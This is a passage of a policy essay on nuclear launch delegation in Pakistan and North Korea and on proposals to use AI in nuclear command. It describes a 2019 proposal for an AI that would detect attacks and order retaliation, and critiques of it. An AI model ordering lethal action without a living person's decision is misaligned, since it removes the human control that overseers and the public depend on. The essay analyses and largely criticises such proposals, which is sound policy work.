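Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, before it had a separate system for controlling them. The next year it fought India in the mountains around Kargil. Narang thinks Pakistan may have briefly let its forces hold usable weapons then, because it had no dedicated nuclear communications.

General Pervez Musharraf built Pakistan's formal nuclear command system. According to the Stimson Center, he created the Strategic Plans Division, a military staff for nuclear matters, in 1999 and the National Command Authority in February 2000. The Federation of American Scientists' *National Command Authority* describes the committee within the authority that controls the use of the weapons. The head of government chairs it, the foreign minister is the deputy, and the other members include the defense and interior ministers and the armed service chiefs. The prime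 minister now chairs the whole authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons R&D Organizations in Nine Nations*.

Formally, a group oversees the use of nuclear weapons in Pakistan, whereas an American president can decide alone. A committee gives some protection against one reckless leader, but it is harder to assemble under attack. Civilian control may also be weaker than the formal structure suggests. When Asif Ali Zardari became president in 2008, he was only "nominally" at the top of the system, in the Stimson Center's words, and military staff run it from day to day.

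In peacetime, Pakistan reportedly stores its warheads separately from its missiles. Narang considers this fairly safe, because the chance of an unprovoked Indian attack without warning is close to zero and Pakistan would have time to assemble its weapons. Separate storage keeps extremists from seizing a complete weapon and a single officer from firing one, but it protects less against people who work inside the storage sites.

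Pakistan also claims to use codes. According to Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier whom Arceneaux interviewed in 2019, the United States once offered Pakistan permissive action links, but Pakistan refused because it suspected the Americans would hide something in the locks to disable its weapons. Pakistan then developed its own equivalent, but Arceneaux cites two other scholars who say it may bypass these locks in a crisis. As with the American Minuteman missiles, knowing that a code exists is of little use without knowing who would hold it when war seems near.

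### Why the Nasr is hard to control

The Nasr is a short-range missile that Pakistan developed to use against an invading Indian army. A long-range missile can stay deep inside Pakistan, where it is easier to protect and to reach by radio, but a Nasr battery has to move up close behind the front to be useful. It might then lose contact with headquarters or be overrun.

If India mobilized its army, Pakistan would probably fit warheads to its Nasr missiles and prepare to move them. It could keep them in secure storage until late in the war, but they might then arrive after the battle was lost. If Pakistan sent them forward locked, India could make them useless by cutting the link that carried the unlock code, and a retired commander of India's strategic forces has suggested that it would try. If Pakistan sent them forward unlocked, the officers with the batteries could fire them without an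 order.

Narang expects Pakistan to choose the last option for at least some of its batteries. He quotes Khan, who served in Pakistan's army and now teaches at the American Naval Postgraduate School, as saying that this part of the force must be designed to fail deadly, so that losing contact would not stop it from firing. In *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2019), Khan also stresses how suddenly Pakistan might have to go from peace to crisis to war, and how cyberattacks could threaten the command system during that transition.

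In such a war, Narang writes, Pakistan might have ten red lines, "one for every Brigadier that has a Nasr battery under his command". Each would have to decide for himself whether the Indian advance threatened the country's existence. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten brigadiers had a 2 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it did. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would fire by mistake would be about 18 percent. Some errors would probably coincide, since the same false rumor could reach several brigadiers, but the risk would still be well above the 2 percent for a single decision-maker.

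Pakistani officials deny that they would delegate launch authority to field commanders. They say the National Command Authority keeps control of every weapon, including the Nasr, in a crisis as well as in peacetime.

The denial can be true even if Narang is right, because he is writing about the ability to fire rather than permission. He accepts that a battery would formally need an order from the National Command Authority. But it is unclear from the denial how an isolated battery would receive that order. Either cutting communications would disarm the Nasr, which would defeat much of its purpose, or the crew would be able to fire without hearing from anyone. Officials also have reasons to give different impressions to different audiences, since they want Washington to believe that the weapons are secure and Delhi to worry that an invasion could escalate out of control.

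No war has tested any of this. The Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* examines Pakistan's behavior in crises with India up to the one in 2025 and finds no nuclear signaling truly intended to show that either country was planning or preparing to use nuclear weapons. This is reassuring about past crises, but none of them put an Indian army deep inside Pakistan, which is the situation the Nasr is meant for.

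India has less reason than Pakistan to release control early, because it does not need nuclear weapons to stop a Pakistani army. Like China, it originally planned to keep its weapons under central control until after it had suffered a nuclear attack. Narang sees signs that India might now act sooner, to destroy Pakistan's long-range weapons before they could be launched, and its submarine crews may be able to fire once they are at sea. South Asian Voices (2026) adds that in a fast-moving crisis India may no longer feel able to keep its warheads and missiles apart. Sethi (2024), in *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*, is more confident and credits both India and Pakistan with robust command systems.

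### North Korea's law of September 2022

North Korea's problem centers more on its leader, whom its enemies have openly discussed killing. Its 2013 nuclear law gave Kim Jong Un, as supreme commander of the armed forces, the exclusive final say over nuclear use, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK's NC3 System*. Killing him was therefore the obvious way to try to prevent retaliation.

North Korea's parliament passed a new law on its nuclear forces on September 8, 2022. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) quotes the main provisions. The law gives Kim Jong Un "monolithic command" of the nuclear forces and "all decisive powers" over them. A command organization, whose members he appoints, helps him make decisions and carry them out. If an attack by hostile forces places the command system "in danger", a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately",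 following an "operation plan decided in advance".

Unlike the rule for Britain's Bomber Command, the clause does not require a nuclear explosion, so a conventional missile aimed at a command bunker might be enough. The clause could also apply while Kim is alive. The law does not specify who decides that the command system is in danger, or whether Kim could stop the strike if he thought it a mistake.

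The same law allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first if it believes an attack on important strategic targets is imminent. In a crisis, Kim might therefore order a strike before any missile landed, and the automatic clause would apply if he waited too long.

### An order, a machine or a warning

The clause could be a standing order to commanders, as the 2022 analysis in 38 North interprets it. Kim would prepare an order in advance, possibly a recorded one, and pass it to his commanders when he feared that an attack might remove him. They would then launch whatever weapons were available from assigned sites at assigned targets, and nobody would be expected to reconsider. The best evidence for this reading is the phrase about a plan decided in advance and the human command organization that takes part throughout. The law also names no successor who would make a fresh decision.

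This would be a very narrow form of predelegation, similar to a British letter that orders retaliation. The article uses "pre-delegation" only for arrangements in which officers use their own judgment, and doubts that Kim would want such an arrangement. He has replaced his senior generals far more often than his father or grandfather did, which suggests he does not trust them much.

Ankit Panda, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave a slightly different version when the law appeared. In The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, he suggests that a senior party official might confirm Kim's death, which would release the weapons. That official would still have to establish that Kim had died, and could delay or refuse to confirm it. No published evidence shows whether North Korea has such a step.

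The most literal reading of "automatically" is a technical mechanism, but there is little other evidence for one. Panda thought it unlikely for the time being. A system like the Soviet Perimeter would need sensors that could recognize an attack and communications that could survive one. Narang mentions rumors that North Korea's nuclear orders once depended on its cell phone network, which an enemy would probably jam at the start of a crisis. He also wrote in 2019 that it would not be irrational for Kim to set up a dead hand, which is a good reason to watch for one but not evidence that North Korea has built it.

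The law was also a threat. In his speech the day it passed, Kim named Kill Chain, a South Korean plan to strike the North's missiles, and possibly its leaders, if a nuclear attack seemed imminent. Yoon Suk-yeol, who had become South Korea's president four months earlier, was putting new emphasis on the plan. North Korean state media then published the clause, whereas Eisenhower's instructions and Perimeter were secret. Panda thinks the clause's basic purpose was to tell Washington and Seoul that killing the leadership would not spare them retaliation, and the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* gives the same interpretation.

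A threat of this kind can deter an enemy even with no real arrangement behind it, as long as the enemy is unsure. But Kim would have had good reason to give his commanders such an order anyway, and doing so takes almost no effort. Most likely, a standing order exists in some form and he publicized it as a warning. It is less certain that the order would reach the missile units during an American attack. If Kim doubted that it would, he would be under pressure to use his weapons early.

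### The constitution of 2026

North Korea has since written nuclear command into its constitution. Its parliament made the latest revisions in March 2026, and the South Korean government released the text in May. Reddy (2026) reports in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* that North Korea first published the text in November, on an official website.

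| Document | Who commands | What happens if command is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 nuclear law | Kim, as supreme commander | No automatic strike |
| 2022 nuclear law | Kim, as president of State Affairs | An automatic strike under a plan made in advance |
| 2026 constitution, Article 89 | Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission | Kim may delegate authority to the nuclear command organization, at any time |

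The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) finds no North Korean mention of delegating nuclear command before the one in the third row. Its discussion says the chairman "should" delegate, but the text it reproduces uses "may", which leaves Kim free never to do so. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) also uses "may".

The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* presented the revision as a new constitutional duty to retaliate if a foreign enemy assassinated Kim, but the passage it quotes comes from the nuclear policy law, and the wording is nearly the same as in 2022. Despite its headline, Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* relays a South Korean account that distinguishes the constitution from the nuclear policy law. On that account, the new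 constitutional article would let the head of the nuclear command, whom Kim appoints, decide on retaliation himself.

Bulin thinks the revision was probably a response to American actions in early 2026. On January 3, American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. On February 28, Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 senior military figures. North Korea's parliament met just over three weeks later. These events may well have made Kim more eager to spell out the arrangement, but they cannot explain the automatic clause, which was already more than three years old.

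Experts disagree about whether the article changed anything in practice. The *Quick Take* says it is highly probable that North Korea had planned for years to transfer launch authority in a war, and that the constitution only made this public. The Institute for the Study of War sees a possible move toward looser control, because North Korea is spreading its weapons among mobile launchers that might lose contact with headquarters. The Institute acknowledges that nobody knows whether Kim would delegate.

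The 2022 law seemed to leave no room for a subordinate's judgment, but Article 89, from 2026, allows some. The two may be meant to work together. If a crisis builds slowly, Kim can hand authority to the nuclear command, and if he dies before doing so, the plan prepared in advance applies. This is only an inference from the texts. If it is right, a general could have the authority to decide on a launch while a standing order already requires one, and it is unclear which would prevail if the general wanted to hold back.

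North Korea's exercises provide a little evidence about launch authority. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, describes realistic simulated nuclear strikes on airbases, ports and command posts in South Korea, and takes them as a sign of skill in authenticating orders and handling warheads in wartime. If anything, practice in authenticating orders suggests that units expect an order from above. In October 2026 North Korea tested several more missiles, one of them to check an upgrade to a tactical system (Cole (2026), *North Korea drops new constitution*), but a missile test does not show who may order a launch.

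The arsenal's growth matters more for control. Han puts it at roughly 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026, with enough material for another 7 to 18 each year. One man can keep sole launch authority over a small force in a few storage sites, but that becomes harder with dozens of short-range weapons near the front. The 2022 article in 38 North predicted a mixed system, in which Kim would keep control of the long-range missiles and let selected units use the tactical ones under stated conditions. North Korea would then have the same problem Pakistan has with the Nasr.

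### Arceneaux on early delegation

Giles David Arceneaux, a political scientist, sorts nuclear states much as Narang does, by when they give their forces the ability to fire. Under what he calls conditional control, leaders keep weapons under central control in peacetime, then assemble them, remove any locks and hand them to field commanders early in a crisis. He puts North Korea in this group, and Narang independently puts both North Korea and Pakistan there.

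Arceneaux argues that such a crisis could turn nuclear even if neither side crossed the other's red lines. He gives three reasons. Preparing the weapons looks like preparing to attack. Military officers gain influence over nuclear decisions just when political leaders most need to keep control of events. The handover also happens when information is at its worst, which makes misjudgments more likely.

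His North Korean example begins with a large American and South Korean military exercise. Kim mistakes it for the start of an invasion, so he has his weapons assembled and gives commanders the ability to use them. American intelligence detects these preparations but cannot tell whether they are defensive. Washington decides to destroy the weapons before they can be used, and North Korea fires whatever survives. Nobody wanted a nuclear war, but each step toward it would seem prudent to the people taking it.

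Arceneaux's broader theory, set out in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (2021), explains a state's choice by three factors: whether it has a stronger conventional enemy nearby, how serious the domestic threats to the regime are, and how independent its military is. The theory rests on fairly good material for such a secretive subject. For his dissertation, *Beyond the Rubicon*, Arceneaux used archives and interviews with political and military figures in India, Pakistan and South Africa.

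Arceneaux concedes that the evidence on North Korea itself is weaker. He relies on the 2022 law, a missile command created in 2012 that reports directly to Kim, and a 2016 state media report that the weapons must be ready to fire at any moment. A party commission appears to hold the warheads until Kim releases them. Arceneaux also notes that there is no evidence of coded locks, but outsiders would be unlikely to see them if they existed. He infers from this, and from North Korea's interest in striking first, that Kim would delegate early.

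The inference is in tension with Arceneaux's own theory, which holds that leaders who distrust their armed forces usually keep control until late. Kim shows every sign of distrusting his, which gives him a reason to keep launch authority even though the outside threat favors delegating it early. The 2022 law looks like an attempt to avoid this choice, because generals can carry out an order written in advance without deciding anything themselves. Article 89 is better evidence for Arceneaux than the 2022 law, since it at least permits the handover he predicted three years earlier.

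The danger may be deliberate. Narang points out that the risk of losing control may deter an invasion, since an attacker would know that crossing the border could put nuclear weapons in the hands of frightened officers. This may well make war less likely, but it does not reduce the danger once a war has begun, and in Arceneaux's example the danger arises without anyone crossing a border.

Arceneaux doubts that outsiders can do much directly about another state's command system. Pakistan and even Britain turned down American locks for their nuclear weapons. He would instead reduce the pressure to delegate, ideally through a treaty limiting tactical nuclear weapons, though he thinks one is unlikely. He suggests that American officials could more easily stop making threats to the regime's survival, such as John Bolton's 2018 talk of a "Libya model" for North Korea. He gave that advice in 2023,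 before the killing of Khamenei. Softer language from Washington would probably reassure Kim much less now.

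## Proposals and rules on launch authority for machines

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an artificial intelligence (AI) system that could order nuclear retaliation. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI would detect an attack, select the matching approved response and direct forces to carry it out. They wrote that their system would differ significantly from the Soviet Perimeter system because it would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

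The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described Lowther and McGiffin's proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button". That is a fair description of the system, but the two argued for it less firmly than the phrase suggests. They wrote that the United States "may need" it, conceded that AI was "no panacea", and said their main concern was that nobody's plans accounted for shrinking decision time.

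### The case for an American system

Missiles had already cut the warning time for an attack from hours to 30 minutes or less, and Lowther and McGiffin expected new Russian and Chinese weapons to cut it further. They quote a RAND engineer on cruise missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound, which might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Other cruise missiles are slower but fly low and take roundabout routes, so radar may miss them altogether. One Russian firm was marketing a launcher that looked like a shipping container.

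Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied a month later in *Whither Skynet?* (2019). He pointed out that hypersonic glide vehicles, which ride up on a ballistic missile and then steer through the atmosphere, are slower over long distances than ordinary ballistic warheads. The president would therefore have more time, though less idea of where they would land. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, could hit coastal cities but not Offutt Air Force Base, far inland in Nebraska, and probably not Washington. O'Brien accepted that submarines off the coast could fire cruise missiles at the capital. He said that dozens of Soviet submarines might have done the same during the Cold War, but his comparison does not show that the danger is small.

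Lowther and McGiffin also doubted that a president could make good use of the few minutes left. They expected the first missiles to hit the command network, leaving any survivors with missing and false information. O'Brien replied that an AI would depend on the same damaged network. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that mastered the board game Go, but a Go player can see every stone on the board. In a war, an enemy would destroy some sensors and feed false data to others. Engineers could make the system ignore doubtful signals, but it might then ignore a real attack. AI has improved enormously since 2019, but even a much better program could not recover data from a destroyed sensor.

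O'Brien preferred to give the president more time, with mobile command posts, backup communications and an Air Force One that could refuel in the air. He also suggested that American submarines could carry letters of last resort, as British ones do.

Lowther and McGiffin considered three other remedies before they turned to AI:

- The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike and then respond. They objected that this meant accepting many American deaths, perhaps including the country's leaders, and replacing missiles in silos with missiles on trucks and trains.
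- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. They called this "antithetical to American values".
- It could place missiles near Russia and China to put them under the same time pressure and push them to negotiate. This would fail if even one of them refused.

Their objections to the second and third remedies are strong, but their objection to the first is weak. Automated retaliation would not save the victims of a first strike either, because it would not stop incoming missiles. They also do not consider the missile submarines that the United States already keeps at sea, which a surprise attack on Washington would not damage.

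The proposal treats two problems as one: the president might die before giving an order, and missiles in silos might be destroyed before they could fire. Only the threat to the silo missiles requires a decision within minutes. If the president is dead, a successor or an authorized commander can order submarines to retaliate hours or days later. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, makes the related point in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that a country without silo missiles would not need to launch on warning of an attack, so a false alarm would be less dangerous, with or without AI.

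The American system would also lack one of Perimeter's safeguards. Perimeter's crew is supposed to wait for nuclear explosions, but a system that had to respond within six minutes would have to act on warning alone.

Lin warns that an enemy might use AI and advanced sensors to find submarines, and the retired general Jack Shanahan gives the same warning in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Submarines now make it possible to wait before firing because they are hard to find. If that changed, there would be pressure to fire their missiles quickly too, and Lowther and McGiffin's argument would be much stronger.

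They also argue that automation would strengthen deterrence, because an enemy has less reason to try to kill the president if it believes retaliation would follow anyway. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports survey evidence that automation makes nuclear threats somewhat more effective. But a publicly known letter or an authorized general could also convince an enemy that retaliation would follow.

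### The tasks short of a launch decision

A machine could help with a nuclear launch without deciding on one. It could detect an attack, sort information, recommend a response or pass on an order.

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that existing early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches. Lin illustrates what could go wrong with a false alarm from November 1979, when somebody loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer. A realistic training tape contains the same sensor data as a real attack, so somebody had to look beyond the sensors to recognize the mistake. Lin concludes that an AI judging from that data would almost certainly have reported a war.

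There is a better case for letting AI sort information, which O'Brien supports despite opposing automated launch. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and photographed it again unloading in Cuba just before the missile crisis. Analysts did not connect the evidence until January 1963. A program that linked the photographs in October might have helped with the "never" side of the dilemma by warning Kennedy's advisers that an invasion force could meet nuclear weapons.

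Using AI to recommend a response is more contentious. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with only minutes to choose cannot properly compare the prepared strike plans. An AI tool could estimate the military effect and civilian deaths for options tailored to the situation. The essay concedes that the president might still choose worse than he would with hours to think and a large staff of advisers. But he would have no time to check the tool's estimates either, and people tend to trust computers too readily, which is known as automation bias.

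Lin writes that in every known arrangement people pass the launch order down a chain of command, and that no leader's button ignites a missile's engines directly. Perimeter appears to be at least a partial exception, since its radio signal fires the silo missiles directly. Removing people from the chain saves seconds, but it may also remove someone who would notice a mistake. When a fault sent an alert order to about thirty Soviet command centers in the 1970s, staff at all but one recognized it as an error.

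Lin also maintains that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. Lowther and McGiffin's article seems to contradict this, unless the president's advance choice of responses counts as the decision. Even then, the machine would determine whether an attack was under way, and no later step would correct an error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software mistook something for an attack once every 50 years on average, and that real surprise attacks came once every 500. Ten out of eleven automated launches would then start a war by mistake.

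### What American commanders want from AI

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, spoke of turning a "data advantage" into a "decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*. In August 2026 Correll told a conference that the Pentagon was modernizing nuclear command and control while integrating AI and autonomous systems, as Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

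None of these statements includes a proposal for a machine that can launch nuclear weapons. They are vague about almost everything else, including which decisions AI would accelerate. Faster analysis could leave a president more of the available time to think, but it could also make officers and advisers expect an answer sooner.

In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. This is consistent with Cotton's testimony only if Cotton meant planning and staff work, not the steps that lead to a launch. In remarks a year later, Correll did not make clear where AI is being added.

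AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more optimistic. It argues that armed forces are adopting AI quickly but not for nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand such decisions to anyone or anything. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission may order a launch. But a leader who doesn't trust his generals might find a machine more acceptable, and the evidence from other authoritarian states is less reassuring. A retired Russian general has written that Perimeter's equipment now has a fully automatic mode, and North Korean law calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if the command system is in danger.

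Shanahan worries most about AI outside the nuclear system. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and a far larger number of ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools can feed into them. An AI-written summary might pass through several offices and shape a nuclear recommendation without anyone in the final meeting knowing AI was involved. Shanahan would at least require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

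### Which states have pledged human control

The broadest collection of official statements is the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the association last reviewed in July 2026. It covers seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, leaving out North Korea and Israel.

| State | Most specific statement | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the 2026 nuclear treaty conference | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" on nuclear use |
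| Russia | Report to the same conference | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" |
| China | Joint statement with the United States, 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, 2022 | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons "at all times" |
| France | Joint paper with the United States and Britain, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" in all critical actions |
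| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution | Support for "meaningful human control" over nuclear use |

The American and French pledges of human control cover both the decision and the information that goes into it, while the Chinese and Indian pledges cover only the decision. Pakistan said that it supports the principle of human control and that all nuclear-weapon states should endorse it, which is slightly weaker than a promise about its own forces. Russia has objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it.

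The American wording has also become looser. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's version of May 2026 promises a human in the loop "in all cases" but drops the reference to all critical actions. Read literally, the new version could allow a machine to perform some critical actions alone as long as a person took part somewhere in the process, though the change may only be an attempt at brevity.

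China had said little on the subject until Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024. According to the American account, both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The version from China's state news agency, which Lin quotes, adds the words "instead of AI". Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had called for such a commitment before the meeting, describe it in War on the Rocks as a valuable first step.

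In section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when officers carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The section does not ban any particular system or address how the president reaches those decisions.

No treaty forbids an automated launch. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow the idea but have not formally committed to renouncing it. The State Department drafted a declaration on responsible military AI that recommended human control over nuclear decisions, but according to Shanahan, the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. The United States,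 Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed a nonbinding document from a 2024 summit in South Korea that restored similar wording.

Diplomacy in 2026 added little. The review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document. In June, UN member states held a three-day exchange in Geneva on military AI in general, the first under UN auspices, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. On November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and made no arms-control commitments, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher's list of what they agreed on, in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026), does not include AI.

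### What the pledges leave open

In 2012 the Pentagon defined "in the loop" for weapons in general as requiring a human operator to select and authorize the specific targets. A person who can only step in to stop the machine is "on the loop". The definition fits a soldier with a guided missile better than a president with a book of strike plans, and nuclear states have not agreed on one of their own. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds little clarity about what states mean by either phrase or by "human control".

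Lin shows how little a pledge to keep a human in the loop might require. He imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader, who then says yes or no. A human is technically in the loop, but the leader knows only what the machine has reported. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", even without firm definitions, because they at least make people discuss what the human is supposed to do.

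None of the statements in the table mentions orders given in advance. Under Lowther and McGiffin's plan, a president would choose the responses, perhaps years before an attack, and the AI would apply them. A government could claim that a human had still made the decision. The plan might even satisfy Section 1638, because missile crews would still turn their keys, which is a positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. But the crews could not tell whether the order had come from a president or a program.

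Britain's pledge raises the same question about people. A submarine captain may open the prime minister's letter only when everyone entitled to give new orders seems to be dead. "Human political control" can then exist "at all times" only if a dead prime minister's instructions count as control. If they do, it is hard to see why instructions stored in a computer would not count too, unless the pledge also requires a living person to judge that the time has come to follow them. A clearer pledge would specify that, after an attack has begun, a person must confirm it and order the response.

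Verifying a pledge would be harder than drafting a better one. During the Cold War, satellites could be used to count silos and monitor missile tests, but they cannot show what software a command center is running. Lin thinks inspectors would do little better, because a government could disguise the purpose of its code. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". If Russia's equipment does have both a human-controlled and an automatic mode, an inspector who found officers at their posts would not learn which mode Russia would use in a war.

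Perry World House is more hopeful about cooperation. Much military AI comes from private companies, so its standards and testing methods are already partly public, and an agreement could refer to them. Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly, so negotiators have more time than the pace of AI research suggests. These are good reasons to expect states could agree on testing, but they do not solve Lin's problem of hidden code.

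A pledge not to automate nuclear retaliation can be useful even if it cannot be verified. A state that wants automated retaliation to deter its enemies has to tell them about it, and would therefore break the pledge publicly. The pledge does much less to restrain a state that wants automation only as a secret backup.

### Lin's test for safer uses

Lin puts more weight on what each state does with its own forces because he does not expect states to be able to check on one another. He proposes six conditions that make a use of AI less risky, and gives predicting when a missile part will fail as an example of a low-stakes use. He does not score the other two uses in this table, but his conditions suggest fairly clear answers for both.

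| Condition | Predicting when parts will fail | Judging whether an attack is under way | Ordering retaliation automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | No | No |
| Companies already do something similar | Yes | Only in part | No |
| People have time to review the result | Yes | A few minutes | No |
| People can check the result against known facts | Yes | For false alarms, but not for missed attacks | No |
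| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | If officers keep other sources | Only if people can still order a launch |
| Something can limit the worst failure | Yes | Officers can reject the alarm | No, since nobody can recall a missile |

The fourth condition is a particular problem for warning systems. Engineers can learn from false alarms, but they have no real attack to test the systems against, because no country has ever been hit by nuclear missiles. Lin considers AI even less suited to judging an enemy's intentions, because there may never be a clear answer to check its judgments against.

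Lin suggests that a use makes more sense the more of the conditions it meets, but he does not claim that they can be added up into a score. His approach is sensible for comparing two versions of the same tool, but it could mislead officials if they treated the list as a tally, since failing the first condition might outweigh meeting the other five. Lin gives the example of an AI that launches missiles. He writes that it would be less dangerous if people could disable a missile after an accidental launch, but that this does not mean anyone should build it.

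Lin's test also covers each use separately, whereas Shanahan worries about how uses combine. A program that ranks satellite pictures and another that summarizes reports might each pass most of the test. If the second relied on the first's mistake, an officer could receive two signs of an attack that seemed independent but came from the same bad picture. American warning officers compare different kinds of sensor to avoid this, so they would need to know which programs share data.

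Some uses of AI could strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously evaluates everyone who works with nuclear weapons for signs such as debt, drug use or mental illness, and Lin suggests that AI could search the large volume of records and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help confirm the identity of people entering a weapons site, for example by how they walk. Feaver and Geers thought a commander's integrity was the last safeguard once he had both the authority and the codes to launch, and better screening would support that safeguard. A false alarm about an officer would also do far less harm than a false alarm about an attack, because a reviewer could have weeks to correct it.

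## What the human cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists eight arrangements under which someone other than the national leader could, or might, have started using nuclear weapons. The row on Pakistan gives what outside analysts expect in a war, because Pakistani officials deny that they would delegate any authority.

| Arrangement | Who receives authority | Trigger | Who judges it | Permitted response | Locks | Return to the center | How public |
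|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American air defense, 1956 | Air-defense commanders | A hostile aircraft over the United States or its coasts | The commander | Nuclear weapons against the aircraft | None at first | Superiors could restrict it by cable | Secret, but a general revealed it in 1957 |
| American senior commanders, from 1957 | A few generals and admirals | A major attack, with no time or means to reach the president | The commander | At most a strike on the whole Soviet bloc and China; more limited after 1968 | None at first; ordered for NATO Europe in 1962 | Lapsed once the president could be reached | Secret; Johnson denied it |
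| Draft order for Cuba, 1962 (never signed) | General Pliyev | An American invasion and lost contact with Moscow | Pliyev | Short-range nuclear weapons against the invaders | None on those weapons, by most accounts | Moscow forbade any use by cable | Secret until 1992 |
| Britain's Bomber Command, 1960s | Its commander | A nuclear attack, with no minister in reach | The commander | Retaliation by all means he had | None | No published rule | Secret at the time |
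| Britain's letters of last resort | Submarine captains | The apparent death of everyone entitled to give orders | The captain | Whatever the letter orders or allows | None | No published rule | Existence public, contents secret |
| Perimeter | A duty crew in a bunker | A preliminary command, then nuclear explosions and lost contact | Sensors and, by most accounts, the crew | Launch of the surviving missiles | The preliminary command supplies part of the codes | Leaders decide if contact survives | Secret at first; Russia has confirmed that it exists |
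| Pakistan's Nasr missiles | Officially nobody; battery commanders might gain the ability | An Indian advance and lost contact | The battery commander | Strikes on the invading army | Codes that officers can reportedly bypass | Unknown | Officials deny delegating |
| North Korea, 2022 and 2026 | The nuclear command organization or its units | Danger to the command system, or Kim's decision to delegate | Not specified | A strike planned in advance | No evidence of any | Not specified | Published |

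In most of these cases, the officer who receives the authority also judges whether its conditions have been met. This is hard to avoid, because anyone in the capital who could reliably confirm the conditions could usually send an order too. Perimeter uses sensors for part of this judgment, which then depends on the sensors' reliability instead of the officer's.

Half the rows contain no known rule for returning authority to the center. The omission is understandable for the British letters, which are written for a situation where nobody is left to take it back. It is more worrying for Pakistan and North Korea, where the leaders might be alive but out of contact.

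### Feaver on time pressure and trust

Feaver's *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* tried to explain why some governments would choose delegative control and others assertive control. Arceneaux's *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (2015) sets out the theory's two main propositions and tests them on India and Pakistan.

Feaver argued that the more urgently leaders need their weapons to be ready, the more likely they are to delegate. Urgency depends on how likely war seems, how vulnerable the weapons and the command system are, and what the weapons are for. For example, Arceneaux writes that France gave its First Army the ability to use short-range nuclear weapons during the Cold War so that Soviet forces could not win even a limited victory.

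Feaver also expected the type of control to depend on relations between civilians and soldiers. He called these relations stable where the military is strong and fairly independent but stays out of politics, and volatile where there have been coups or where leaders use extraordinary measures to keep officers in line. He expected stable relations to lead to delegative control, because leaders who trust their officers can let them hold usable weapons, and volatile relations to lead to assertive control.

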